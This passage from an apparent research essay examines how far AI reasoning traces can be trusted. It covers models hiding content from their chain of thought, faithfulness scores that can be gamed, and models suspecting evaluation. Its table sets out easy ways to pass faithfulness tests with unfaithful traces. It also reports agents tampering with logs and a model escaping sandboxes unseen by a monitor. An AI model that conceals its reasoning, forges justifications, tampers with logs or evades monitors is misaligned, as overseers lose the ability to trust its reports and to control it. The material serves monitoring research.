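Assuming honest runs never mention hacking, a trace that didn't mention it was about nine times as common in honest runs as in hacking runs at the start of training, but less than three times as common by the end. The training run was small, and we can't use its result to estimate how much Anthropic's accidental exposure of traces changed the Claude models.

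### How far models can control their traces

A model could forge its reasoning more capably if it could control what it wrote in its trace. This ability is difficult to test directly, so researchers ask models to follow harmless instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid a particular word or to write in Spanish. In CoT-Control, a 2026 benchmark, Yueh-Han and colleagues found that models easily followed such instructions in their final answers but mostly failed to follow them in their traces, though larger models did better.

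This is less reassuring than it looked, because Van Deventer and colleagues found that part of the difficulty comes from the first word. Qwen3-32B gives "Okay" a probability of 99.89% at the start of a trace, and an instruction to write differently hardly changes that. Once the model has begun as usual, it tends to continue as usual. Its average compliance with eight instructions was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rose to 0.254 when the researchers prevented it from starting with "Okay" or "Alright", and to 0.490 when they also gave it an example to imitate. Other 2026 studies that they cite increased control with small amounts of extra training or with stronger prompts.

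Low scores on these benchmarks therefore partly reflect a habit that a small change can break. Cheng gives another reason for caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its traces than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist.

Leaving things out matters more for concealment than writing in capitals, and it seems to be a separate skill. Across twelve models, scores on the two avoidance instructions correlated at 0.74 with each other, but their correlations with scores on the six instructions to add or restyle text averaged −0.29. Skill at adding and restyling tended to go with traces that were easier to monitor, while skill at leaving things out was sometimes associated with harder-to-monitor ones. An average over all the instructions could therefore rise while the skill that matters for concealment fell. Even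 the avoidance scores are only a proxy for the ability to conceal reasoning, because a model that can avoid a word can't necessarily write a convincing false argument.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests of more recent models. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), these models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggle to do so throughout a trace of tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly instructed the models to omit the content and has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

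### Training for a higher faithfulness score

Developers could instead reward traces that score well on a faithfulness metric. Whether this would help depends on what the metric measures. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether training a model for one metric improves its scores on others. Their system, FaithMATE, works as follows:

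1. A model writes several traces for the same question.
2. One metric scores them, and the system keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring traces.
3. The model trains either to prefer the first to the second, or simply to imitate the first.
4. The researchers measure the trained model on the other metrics.

Four of the metrics were perturbation tests, which cut the trace short, inserted a mistake, replaced the trace with dots or reworded it. Another metric used the unlearning method of Tutek and colleagues. Sun and colleagues ran the experiment on three small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

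Training for one perturbation test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests were unrelated, about 36 of 72 would improve by chance, so the tests overlap but are not interchangeable. Training a model to be sensitive to inserted mistakes lowered its score on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases. A plausible reason, suggested by Sun and colleagues, is that a model scores higher on the rewording test by keeping its answer when the text changes, and on the other three by changing its answer.

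Training with the unlearning metric carried over more reliably. It improved scores on the perturbation tests in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions, after the researchers left out one model whose training had gone badly. They recommend the unlearning metric as the safer training target. Training on the perturbation tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, though the size of the gain varied a lot.

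Sun and colleagues claim only that they can measure how far these metrics agree, not that any of them is valid. In one of their examples, a model chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health both before and after training. Before training, its trace argued that spas were mainly for relaxation and beauty treatments. After training, the trace argued that rest improves health and that a spa trip fits best. The second trace supports the answer, which might mean that the model now reasons from the stated fact, or that it has learned to write a better justification for the same choice. The metrics can't rule out the second explanation, because an answer can also depend on an invented step.

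A score can also be easy to raise. When the researchers combined two trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B without further training, the resulting model scored 0.38 on the test that cuts traces short. The separate versions had scored 0.15 and 0.17, and the original model 0.12. The combined model did worse than the original on the rewording test, but a developer who reported only the first result could say that faithfulness had tripled.

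*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a training method meant to avoid rewarding traces for merely looking faithful. The method leaves the reward unchanged but alters how the model learns from it, for example by preventing the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during the learning step. This encourages the model to put the information it uses for the answer into the trace. In experiments with arithmetic problems that included hints and programming tasks that the model could cheat on, the method made shortcuts more visible in the traces. No judge reads the trace during training, so the model can't learn to please one. However, the researchers still needed metrics and judges to decide whether the method had worked.

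### When a model suspects a test

Error rates measured in a test apply to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In an AISI test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

Suppose the illustrative test flags 70% of unfaithful traces when the model suspects an evaluation, but only 40% in ordinary use, because the model writes less there. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a flag's likelihood ratio would fall from 2.33 to 1.33. A flag would then raise the probability that a trace is unfaithful from 26% to 32%, instead of to 45%, and repeating the original test would not reveal the difference. The test could also flag more unfaithful traces in ordinary use than under evaluation, if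 suspicion makes a model more guarded. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them they were being monitored.

The 96% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison to ordinary conversations. If Mythos 5.2 also considers that it might be under evaluation in 96% of those, the thought doesn't distinguish tests from real use, and the model's behaviour may be the same in both. An earlier model, Mythos 5, mistook the real internet for a simulation, so models can suspect a test when there isn't one. A model can also consider that it might be under evaluation without acting on that thought.

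Anthropic has some evidence that models act on the suspicion that they are being tested. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's own behavioural tests, which a judge then scored. The judge scored 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 as showing that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed or by how much. The test results would be too favourable if a model behaved better because it suspected a test, and too harsh if it took more risks because it thought nothing was real.

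In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on the same tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Error rates measured on models from 2024 or 2025 may therefore be of little use for judging a trace from a late-2026 model.

### The cost of passing without being faithful

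One way to compare the historian's tests is by what a model would have to do to pass each one with an unfaithful trace. If this is easy, a pass is weak evidence of faithfulness now and will probably become weaker as models adapt to training.

| Test | An easy way to pass | What makes passing harder |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Write a coherent argument and omit the real influence | Many related questions, or changes to the stated reason |
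| Anachronism | Present the steps in the usual order | Checks for an early answer in the activations |
| Provenance | None needed, because a good log can contain a false account | A task that the model can't do without writing |
| Corroboration | Make claims that nobody can check | Logs out of the model's reach, and reruns |

**Internal consistency** is easy to achieve within a single trace, because models already write coherent text. Consistency across related questions in separate conversations is harder, because the model has to follow a stable rule, but that rule can be a bias. A test that changes the factor the model gives as its reason is harder still to pass. If a model said it based loan decisions on income, and its decisions consistently changed with the applicant's income but not with irrelevant details, it would be deciding largely by income, so its stated reason would be mostly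 true.

A model can easily avoid an anachronism in its text, as the taxi problem showed, though steps towards a wrong answer must still contain an error. To evade a probe, the model would have to use an early answer while keeping it out of the activations that the probe can read. Ordinary training gives a model no obvious reason to do this, but a developer would create one by using the probe's result as a reward.

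**Provenance** is hard to fake because a model can't rewrite its own training history. But a complete log can still contain a rationalization, so provenance mostly helps a reader choose which starting rate and error rates to use. The exception is a task the model can't do without its trace, but newer models can do more without one. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that AISI estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

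**Corroboration** is the test that takes the most effort to beat when a claim concerns an action, because the model must either perform the action or interfere with the record of it. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with their own logs. The agents described this openly in their traces, and METR found no evidence that any of them had succeeded in altering their reasoning.

False claims about motives are easier to get away with because checking them requires rerunning the model or examining its activations. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight of AI might deteriorate. They report that companies are beginning to use simple probes in some products, but they judge the more advanced methods of reading activations too immature for broad use where safety depends on them.

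Even records of actions offer less protection when the misbehaviour is simple. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.
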